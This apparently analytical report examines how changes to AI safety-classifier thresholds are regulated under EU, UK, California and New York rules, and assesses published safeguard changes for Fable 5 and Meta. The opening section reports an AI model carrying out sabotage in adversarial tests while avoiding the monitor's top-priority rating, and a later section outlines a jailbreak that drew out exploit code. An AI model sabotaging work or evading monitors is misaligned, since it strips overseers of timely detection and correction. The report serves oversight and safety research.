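Earlier in the year, OpenAI had measured its response time from the end of each interaction. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents that reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes after it ended. An agent that misbehaved at the start of a six-hour task could therefore have gone unreviewed for about six and a half hours. Measuring response time from detection is a clear improvement for long tasks, provided the classifiers detect the problem.

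OpenAI later added a similar monitor to Astra for customers. OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's threshold values but describes them as conservative, which in context seems to mean that the monitor triggers readily. It runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It can pause or end many conversations automatically, but for some API requests it can only send an alert, because it can't link them into one conversation.

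The company's internal monitoring also ranks the problems it finds, and only the top priority, P0, pages the security team. In adversarial tests, GPT-6 Sol sometimes avoided a P0 rating while carrying out sabotage. A monitor can therefore detect an agent's behaviour but rank it too low to bring anyone in quickly. To test a change to such a system, the developer has to measure how long an alert takes to reach a person, as well as how often the first classifier triggers.

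## What laws and codes require when a safeguard changes

Before the invented company raises its threshold from 0.50 to 0.80, it has to find out whether it must first tell a regulator or complete a new risk assessment. Most of the relevant laws and codes apply when a company changes a "model" or a "service", or when its argument that a model is safe no longer holds. None mentions a classifier's threshold, so the company has to work out whether raising its threshold meets either condition. This example assumes that the company trained its own very large model, earns more than $500 million a year, and has customers in the EU, the UK, California and New York.

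### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with CBRN weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The same overview says the Commission could start enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. The people who led the drafting expected the rules on systemic risk to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

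A company that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it releases a model. The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification.

The code gives five examples of such grounds, including new capabilities, serious incidents and a change in how people use the model. A weaker filter is not on the list, but any condition that the company named in its own report is. The invented company's assessment needs a catch rate of at least 90%, so its report should name a lower rate as a condition that ends the justification. Moving the threshold to 0.80 would then require an update, because the estimated catch rate there is 85%. Moving it to 0.55,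 where tests showed 94%, would not require one on this ground.

The code does mention weaker safeguards in its rules on the company's safety framework, the document that describes how the company manages these risks. The company has to reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become "materially less effective". The reassessment covers the company's procedures and whether staff followed them, so it does not replace an updated Model Report.

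The deadline for the update depends on whether the company has made "a deliberate change to a model". If it has, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before customers get the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable" time after learning of the problem. Either way, the company must get the new report to the AI Office within five business days of final internal approval.

A threshold change is deliberate, but it is less clear that it changes the model. Under the code's glossary, versions with different safety mitigations are versions of the same model, and the code lists filtering of inputs and outputs as a mitigation. On that reading, the model behind a threshold of 0.80 is a new version, and the company has to do the assessment first. The counterargument is that this part of the code covers models, not AI systems, and that a separate classifier belongs to the system around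 the model.

The first reading is probably better. Under the code, signatories are to interpret its terms in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. On the narrower reading, a company could switch its filter off altogether and assess the consequences afterwards.

In a full assessment, signatories can reuse parts from earlier ones that are still appropriate, such as the invented company's evidence about its red team's skill.

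The code also requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, but the company can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (roughly, what its tools and setting allow it to do) haven't changed. A new threshold doesn't change the first two. It might not count as a change in affordances either, although an appendix lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources". A company could therefore loosen a filter in several steps that it considers too small to report, and argue that the six-month update didn't have to cover them either. Naming a minimum catch rate in the Model Report prevents this, because the minimum stays the same however many steps the company takes.

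Whatever it reports, a signatory must keep a detailed, up-to-date description of its safety mitigations and give it to the AI Office on request. It must retain this documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. A complete description would include every threshold the company has used, whether looser or stricter than the one before. The public would see less, because signatories publish only summaries and can remove details that would help attackers.

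### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Another part of the AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. These duties do not apply yet. The invented assistant would not be high-risk merely because its model is capable, but a version sold for hiring could be.

The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

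Article 43 adds that, for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, changes planned and documented in advance are not substantial modifications, much like changes under the FDA's plans for medical devices. This exemption may not cover an engineer's edit to the threshold of an unchanged classifier, because the edit doesn't make the classifier learn. But the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes the provider planned in the first assessment, so a provider that had included a range of 0.50 to 0.55 in that assessment could move the threshold within that range.

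A move to 0.80 would fall outside the plan, but it would require a new assessment only if it also affected the intended purpose or compliance with the requirements, which cover matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Loosening a bioweapons filter may have little effect on how accurately a hiring tool ranks applicants, so even a large change to the filter might not require a new assessment under these rules.

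### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). New York's law uses the same definition, which excludes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Neither law therefore applies when such a company sets the threshold of a classifier it has put in front of someone else's model.

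A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides what counts, so it could count only retraining. The law's definition of a frontier model also favours a narrow reading, because it covers the trained model and does not mention the software around it. Raising a classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 therefore probably doesn't by itself require a new transparency report.

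The developer's own framework may still require a new assessment. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promises a new red-team exercise whenever anyone loosens the bioweapons classifier, skipping that exercise would break the law. This also gives companies a reason to write their frameworks vaguely, since a promise to "review safeguards as appropriate" is much harder to break.

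A company that makes a material change to its framework, such as dropping a promise, must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would rarely apply to a threshold change itself, because a framework describes procedures and seldom lists each classifier's settings.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Suppose the company reports on its website that its classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in tests. If a spokesperson who knows about the move to 0.80 still repeats that figure, that could well be a violation. Leaving the old page online is less clearly a violation, since the figure was true when published. The company can avoid the problem by giving the date and configuration beside every result.

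The rules cover monitors on a company's own agents more closely than filters on customers' requests. A large developer has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If the developer loosens an internal monitor and reassesses the risk, the next summary should include the result, but without a reassessment the developer may have nothing to send.

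### New York's RAISE Act and audits in Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the governor has signed the final version. The amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) largely follows California's law. It uses the same "substantially modified" test, lets each large developer set the criteria, and has the same 30-day rule and ban on misleading statements.

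New York requires a large developer to describe its procedures "in detail", which makes a vague framework somewhat harder to defend. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework, of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

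The act also creates an office that can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks to document and review their monitoring thresholds under Part 504. The office could use its powers to adapt that rule and require AI developers to record threshold changes. Until it does, the act does not clearly require anyone to report loosening a classifier's threshold.

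Illinois' SB 315 includes audits, which could find changes that a developer never reported. An auditor who compared a classifier's configuration history with the tests on file would notice, for example, that the company had validated a threshold of 0.50 but was running 0.80. An auditor who checked only whether the company had followed its own framework could miss this if the framework didn't mention thresholds. An audit's value here therefore depends on whether the auditor gets the settings as well as the policies.

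### Rules for online platforms

Two laws for online platforms deal more directly with changed filters, because they cover the whole service and not just a model.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires a service to do a further risk assessment before making any "significant change" to its design or operation. The new assessment only has to cover the effects of the proposed change. Ofcom, the regulator, says in its guidance that a change is more likely to be significant if, for example, it affects many users or a vulnerable group such as children. The guidance also covers changes that affect how well the safety measures from the last assessment work.

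The last of these describes a threshold change well. A move to 0.80 would triple the number of harmful exchanges the classifier misses, so a service covered by the Act should assess the change beforehand. The guidance sets no figure for how much weaker a measure must become before an assessment is needed, and a move from 0.50 to 0.51 would presumably not require one.

But the Act may not cover the invented assistant. As Parliament passed it, the Act applies these duties to services where users can encounter one another's content, and to search services. A chatbot that lets users share characters they have created could fall into the first category, and one that searches many websites could fall into the second. An assistant that only answers one person at a time would fall into neither. Even if the Act applies, the risk assessment is about illegal content, and some answers that help an attacker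 may be legal to publish.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. They must assess their systemic risks every year, and also before introducing "functionalities" that are likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider how their content moderation systems influence the risks.

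A new threshold changes how an existing function works, so a platform could argue that it isn't a new functionality and that assessing it can wait for the annual assessment. The Act doesn't settle this. That argument would be weak if the platform began requiring much higher confidence before its filters removed a post, as Meta did in 2025, because such a change can affect millions of posts at once.

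Article 34 can also apply when a platform tightens a safeguard. The systemic risks it covers include harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, so a platform that lowers a threshold and removes far more lawful posts may increase one of the risks it has to assess. The state laws on frontier AI have no comparable provision for blocked users.

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms do this twice a year. Outsiders might see the effect of a threshold change in these figures, although an average over many filters could easily hide it.

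### What the developers' own frameworks cover

In a post about SB 53, Anthropic explains that its Frontier Compliance Framework is meant to satisfy that law and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The duty to comply with a published framework clearly covers a promise about classifiers in the Frontier Compliance Framework, but the company could argue that the duty doesn't apply to a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

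Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the voluntary policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which estimate risk across all the models the company has deployed. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to ask for outside review of those reports. Version 3.3, from May 2026, refined how the company updates its account of an individual model's risks between regular reports. These updates could be the natural place to address a loosened classifier, but the log entry contains no mention of changed safeguards.

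An earlier version, from March 2025, committed Anthropic to re-evaluating its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a stronger set of required safeguards. A company also needs a rule for when its safeguards get weaker. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 came closer to such a rule. They included validating and testing classifiers after rapid retraining, and allowed looser safeguards for some partners only after the company had vetted those partners, on the reasoning that the vetting would make up for the weaker filter.

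The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a more useful test. The framework applies again when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model means that the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. A large threshold change should meet this test, because a red-team result obtained at a threshold of 0.50 does not reasonably apply at 0.80. But OpenAI's examples are bigger changes, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, so an employee in a hurry could conclude that a configuration edit doesn't count.

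The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for updating a model's safety case after release and sending material updates to a governance body for review. These updates mainly respond to what the company learns through monitoring. This process could catch a new jailbreak, but it's less clear that deliberately loosening a safeguard would lead to a review before the change took effect.

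Of the three, OpenAI's wording comes closest to requiring the company to reopen its assessment when it weakens a safeguard. Any of these companies could make that rule explicit in a sentence, for example by stating that setting a threshold outside the tested range counts as a substantial modification. That sentence would also become legally enforceable if it were in a framework published under SB 53.

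### The move from 0.50 to 0.80

For the invented company, the rules work out like this:

| Rule | Does the move count? | What the company has to do, and when | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Very probably, because the catch rate falls below the 90% that the assessment needs | Update the Model Report and send it within five business days of approval. Finish the full assessment before release if this is a change to the model | Whether a separate classifier is part of the "model" |
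| AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably not for a general assistant | A new conformity assessment if a high-risk version no longer meets the requirements, once the duties apply | Whether a misuse filter affects those requirements |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the company's framework covers it | Follow the framework, and correct any claims that are now misleading | What "substantially modified" means, and whether an old web page counts as a new statement |
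| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Whether the new office will require more |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, if the Act covers the assistant | Assess the effects before making the change | How much weaker a safeguard must become |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Only if the Commission has designated the service as very large | Assess the change beforehand if its impact would be critical, otherwise in the annual assessment | Whether a new threshold is a "functionality" |

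The company can deal with most of the unclear points by completing one assessment before the change and using it for every regulator. Its own approval process would require nearly all of this work anyway.

The EU code, however, allows a signatory to keep offering a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. The invented company's assessment fails at a catch rate of 85%, so it could not go ahead just by reporting the new figures accurately to the AI Office.

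## Judging published threshold changes from the outside

Customers, journalists and independent researchers rarely see a developer's configuration history or test results. They usually see an announcement, which can be accurate but omit the most important number. The invented company could truthfully announce that moving its threshold to 0.80 had cut interruptions by 79%, and readers could not tell that misses had tripled.

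### Six questions for an announcement

A reader can learn more by asking the same questions about every change:

1. What moved? It could be the threshold, the classifier, the definition of harmful content or the action after a trigger. If the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both improved, something other than the threshold changed.
2. Why did the developer make the change? The reason is a clue to what it measured.
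3. What did the developer re-test, and who did the testing? Useful details include the exact configuration, the number of attempts, and whether the testers could adapt their attacks.
4. Does the developer report misses as well as false alarms?
5. Did it update its risk assessment? The document has to cover the date of the change, and a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that.
6. Can it reverse the change? It would need the old version, a reason that would make it go back, and a way to re-examine what got through in the meantime.

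Many announcements leave some of these questions unanswered, but a missing answer doesn't prove that the company skipped a test. The company may have left out details that would help attackers, or written for customers who wanted to know whether their questions would be answered. The reader should record the missing detail as "not reported". The omission is more worrying if the same company reported that detail for an earlier change.

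News coverage seldom supplies the missing information. Ten articles that repeat a company's figure are still one source. Articles can also change details, as one did when reporting GPT-5.5's configuration problem.

### Fable 5's launch setting

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for a small group of vetted organisations, Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Fable 5's safety therefore depended heavily on its classifiers.

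The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When one fired, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic set the biology and chemistry classifier to catch most requests on those subjects, harmless or not. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but was no longer sure that this was enough. It described the new safeguards as stricter than ideal and said it chose them so that it could release the model as soon as was safe.

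The strictness came from the safety margin of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers than in any earlier launch. One benefit of a wide margin is that weak jailbreaks don't get clearly harmful requests past the classifier. Suppose that clearly harmful requests score 0.70 or more, the threshold is 0.30, and someone finds a wording that lowers any score by 0.25. That wording gets through requests that would normally score up to 0.55, none of which are clearly harmful. With a threshold of 0.50, it would get through requests that normally score up to 0.75, including some clearly harmful ones.

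Outsiders could measure how the margin affected users. Anthropic reported from early data that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure can't be compared with a flag rate per exchange. If every session had 20 exchanges and triggers were independent, a fallback in 5% of sessions would mean a trigger in only about 0.26% of exchanges. The average also gives little information about the fallback rate for any one subject.

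*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a test of Fable 5 by the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. With the fallback switched on, Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, and the score was 93.18%. When every refusal counted as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%. The difference comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 got right, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of a set of ordinary exam questions. Anyone can repeat this test after a threshold change, so false alarms are the easiest part of an announcement to check.

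Misses are harder to check from outside, and almost all the launch evidence on them was about cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations hadn't found one for long agent tasks either, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Another partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests it tested, with or without 30 public jailbreak techniques.

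The launch post contains no comparable figures for the biology classifier. That matters less while the classifier blocks almost the whole subject, because it only has to recognise that a question is about biology. Once a developer narrows such a filter, the classifier has to distinguish dangerous biology from harmless biology, which is much harder, and the evidence from launch is of little use for judging how well it does this.

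### Changes in the first week

Fable 5's safeguards also seem to have changed between the main announcements. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on 10 June but got a normal answer by the time the article came out. One question is weak evidence, because the earlier conversation or randomness in the system could explain the difference. But the timing fits a post covered in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, in which Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, said the company was tuning its biology and cyber classifiers to fire less often on harmless requests.

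An outsider who tested Fable 5 on 9 June and again in August would be measuring the combined effect of every adjustment made in between. Testers should record the date and time of each run and repeat a fixed set of questions every few days, much as a developer reruns its stored exchanges.

The main subject of the same post was a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. At launch, the system made its answers to such requests less useful without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be aimed more narrowly and raise few false alarms. ClaudeDevs warned that the switch would mean more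 false positives for a while.

So a decision about what users see after a trigger also changed how often the safeguard fires. Few published safeguard changes are documented as clearly as this one. The 11 June entry in the changelog of Anthropic's system card describes the new behaviour and lists the sections the company revised because of it.

### The July cyber classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cyber classifier.

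In this case, Anthropic tightened its classifier and explained what had changed. It trained an improved version that blocked the behaviour described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

The 99% is the rate at which the classifier caught one known technique after Anthropic had trained it to stop that technique. The announcement doesn't say how many attempts or variations the figure covers. It doesn't mean that Fable 5 blocks 99% of cyberattacks, because nobody measured the rate for cyberattacks in general.

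This time, outside researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same verdict but attributes it to Anthropic, so it isn't independent confirmation. The public can't tell from this verdict how long CAISI tested, what it tried, or how much the new classifier improved on the old one.

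The government lifted the controls, and it would have had little reason to allow the model back if it thought the safeguards were weak. This is some further evidence for the safeguards, but it is fairly limited because the government may have had other reasons too.

It is also unclear how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic considered it minor because the prompts reached only into the safety margin. In its own tests, much less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier did little to reduce risk and interrupted programmers more often. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion while its product was off the market.

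An agreed scale would make such disputes easier for outsiders to judge. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion.

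The risk assessment is the hardest part to trace. As of 22 July, the system card's changelog had no entry after 25 June, so the card still described the launch safeguards and did not mention the new classifier. The company's next general risk assessment covered the period up to 15 July, which includes the classifier's first two weeks.

### The August biology classifier

On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguard, which took more than the simple adjustment that headlines and summaries suggested. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content. The new version describes harmless uses in detail. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained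 the classifier. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, accurately calls the result a rewrite and not a removal.

A retrained classifier, unlike a higher threshold, can cut false alarms without missing more harm. Anthropic's diagram of the update shows the boundary of blocked content moving outwards so that it covers less harmless material. Anthropic also says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Some of the reduction in false alarms probably came from better classification and some from a smaller safety margin. An outsider can't tell how much came from each without the catch rates before and after the update.

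The headline result was a drop of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's testing. A made-up example shows why this doesn't settle the question of safety. Suppose the old classifier sent 10,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model, 20 of them harmful:

| Biology fallbacks a day | Harmless | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 9,980 | 20 | 10,000 |
| New classifier, if it judges better | 1,480 | 20 | 1,500 |
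| New classifier, if it misses more | 1,490 | 10 | 1,500 |

Both new versions reduce fallbacks by 85%. One catches every harmful request that the old classifier caught, and the other lets half of them through.

The 85% also applies only to biology. The effect on all of a product's fallbacks depends on how many of them were about biology to begin with:

reduction in all fallbacks = 85% × biology's share of fallbacks

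If biology caused 60% of the fallbacks in a general chat product, for example, total fallbacks there would fall by 51%. In a coding tool where biology caused 10%, they would fall by 8.5%, and most programmers wouldn't notice. These shares are invented, and the formula assumes that biology fallbacks fell by the same proportion in both products, but a single figure across several products can easily hide a difference this large.

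Anthropic's statement about misses is much vaguer than its statement about fallbacks. The company verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could describe a catch rate of 99% or 85%. The announcement gives no miss rate and reports no red-teaming of the new version. It names no outside tester, whereas the July announcement named CAISI. The outside experts gave feedback on the changes, which is useful for finding badly drawn rules but doesn't test whether someone can get around the classifier.

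Anthropic may still have run those tests. A company that believes its model could help people make biological weapons has strong reason to test a looser filter, and good reason to keep private the details of what gets through. But Anthropic could have published each version's catch rate on the same set of test requests without revealing the requests.

Anthropic's public commitments also cover tightened safeguards better than loosened ones. In June, Anthropic promised to give the US government the new safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, for independent testing. It also promised early access to the safeguards that accompany new frontier models. Neither promise clearly covers the August update, which wasn't a response to a jailbreak or part of a new model's release.

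Fable 5 still falls back when asked about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic plans to serve people who do this work through trusted access programmes, which check who they are before giving them a looser filter.

The June and August posts also show that Anthropic switched the model that receives blocked biology requests from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5. The number of fallbacks wouldn't reveal this change. Anthropic says that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological ability and can't help a malicious user as much. Even so, a risk assessment has to consider what Opus 5 can do and which safeguards it has, because it now answers the requests that trigger the classifier.

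Anthropic presumably still has the old classifier, but the announcement doesn't say what would lead the company to restore it. Under a policy from the launch, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days for safety purposes, then deletes it in almost all cases. If someone found a serious gap in the August classifier within that time, the company could check the answers already given by running a corrected classifier over the stored conversations to see who had used the gap. Anthropic would begin deleting the earliest of those conversations on about 6 September.

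### Looking for the August change in later documents

Readers can check two later documents to see whether Anthropic reassessed the risk. The company published a Risk Report on 14 August, a week after loosening the classifier. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, the report covers the company's models and actions only as of 15 July, three weeks before the change.

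Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September. In it, Anthropic treats the model as possibly able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judges the risk of catastrophe this way to be low but not negligible, and lists real-time classifiers first among the protections that keep it low. So Anthropic made a new risk judgement after the August change, and that judgement relies on the kind of safeguard Anthropic had changed.

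The card adds little about how well the biology classifier works. Anthropic says only that Fable 5.1 has "the same biological safeguards" as Fable 5, without giving a date or version number. The August version is much more likely than the June one, since returning to the June version would have blocked homework questions again. The table of contents lists sections on what the cyber safeguards cover and how they held up against internal and external attacks, but the tests it lists for biology are only about what the model can do. Results for the biology classifier could still appear under another heading or in a document that Anthropic hasn't published.

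The card is more informative about cybersecurity and shows how a new definition can change the figures. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, whereas in June, prompts that got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities counted as a bypass. Once a developer allows an activity, letting it through is no longer a miss, and blocking it is a false alarm. The miss and false-alarm rates can therefore change even if every score stays the same. Anyone comparing the two models should apply the same set of labels to both.

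The choice of baseline affects comparisons too. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. The July classifier increased false alarms on coding work after that launch, so programmers who used Fable 5 in August may have noticed a bigger improvement than the one Anthropic reports. Anthropic also says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber abilities, and that the model's classifiers still fire more readily than those on Opus 5.

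The August Risk Report does show that Anthropic will revise a published judgement when it finds that a safeguard wasn't working as assumed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the coverage of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, which left conversations with contractors unfiltered from May 2025 to April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, adds that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. After disclosing it, the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

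In that case, the contractors' traffic bypassed the classifier while the threshold stayed the same, as with the exemptions that an auditor has to look for in routing rules. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so the practical harm may have been small. But outsiders reading Anthropic's assessments during those eleven months could not have discovered the gap, because the company itself didn't know about it. Careful reading can show whether a developer's published claims are consistent, but checking whether they are true requires access to the running system.

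### Meta's lower thresholds in October 2023

Social media companies have adjusted classifier thresholds for much longer than AI developers have, and two changes at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have an unusually full public record. Missing one insult does far less damage than missing one set of weapon instructions, but the same questions apply, and an outside body has tried to answer some of them.

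The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that Meta had lowered its threshold for hiding comments after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. Meta's systems normally hid a comment when they classified it as hostile speech with at least 80% certainty. The company cut this to 40% for much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

The last step extended hiding to comments that scored from 25% to 40%. If the scores were well calibrated, between 60% and 75% of those comments would have broken no rule. At the original 80% threshold, a hidden comment would have had at most a 20% chance of being harmless. If the classifier was less accurate in Arabic than its scores implied, the share of harmless comments would have been higher still. The lowest threshold applied to only one population, so that population bore most of the extra mistakes, which would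 barely change a global false-alarm rate.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its content decisions, confirmed in two urgent cases decided in December 2023 that Meta had temporarily lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. The Board recognised that the change would help Meta catch more harmful content when it had too few people to review everything. It also found that the change made mistaken removals of legitimate posts about the conflict more likely.

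One of the cases shows how such a mistake can persist. Meta's automated systems removed an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, then rejected the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage. Meta restored the video, with a warning screen, only after the Board took up the case. It isn't clear whether the video would have stayed up under the old thresholds, but an appeal to another classifier can do little to correct a classifier's errors.

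The Board also found that Meta still hadn't restored its old thresholds on 11 December, about two months after the attack, although the lower ones were supposed to be temporary. Meta hadn't announced this, and the public learned it because an outside body could question the company.

### Meta's higher thresholds from January 2025

Meta moved in the opposite direction on 7 January 2025. In a post called *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that its systems would need much higher confidence before taking content down. They would concentrate on serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and Meta would act on less serious ones only after someone reported them. Meta also dropped most of its demotions, which reduce how many people see a suspicious post, and required more confidence for the rest.

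Kaplan supported the change by saying that Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and thought one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes. That is a reasonable argument for raising a threshold, but it covers only the errors the change would reduce. The post did not give the old or new thresholds, or estimate how much more harmful content people would see.

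In April 2025, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and for not saying publicly what human-rights due diligence it had done beforehand, if any. This criticism does not rule out an assessment that Meta kept private. The Board called on Meta to examine whether relying less on automated detection would affect some parts of the world more than others, especially countries in or recently out of a crisis.

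Meta did publish figures on both kinds of error afterwards. In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, it reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States than in the previous quarter. It also reported the prevalence of harmful content, which is the share of views that go to material that breaks its rules, estimated from a sample of views. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of roughly 30% to 50%. Meta attributed the second rise partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

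Prevalence is a useful measure because it includes what the filters missed. Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 don't include a comparable measure. Prevalence would be harder for an AI developer to measure, because harmful exchanges are much rarer than rude comments.

Meta's reported drop in mistakes is for the United States, but the Board was most worried about countries in crisis, and a worldwide average could hide a sharp rise in one of them. Meta also rewrote its rules on hateful conduct on the day it raised the thresholds, and allowed some posts it used to remove. Those posts no longer count as violations, so the reported prevalence of hateful content could stay flat while people saw more of them. Because Meta changed its thresholds, its rules and its reliance on user reports together, outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from the thresholds.

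### The four changes side by side

"Not reported" in this table means that the company's public account of the change doesn't include the answer.

| Question | Fable 5, July 2026 | Fable 5, August 2026 | Meta, October 2023 | Meta, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What moved? | A new cyber classifier that blocks more | New rules and a retrained biology classifier that blocks less. Blocked requests now go to Opus 5 | Lower confidence thresholds, reportedly from 80% to 40% and then 25% for some comments | Higher confidence thresholds, fewer automatic searches and new rules |
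| Why? | A reported bypass, followed by export controls | Too many harmless questions blocked | Fear of missing harmful content after the 7 October attack | Too many mistaken removals |
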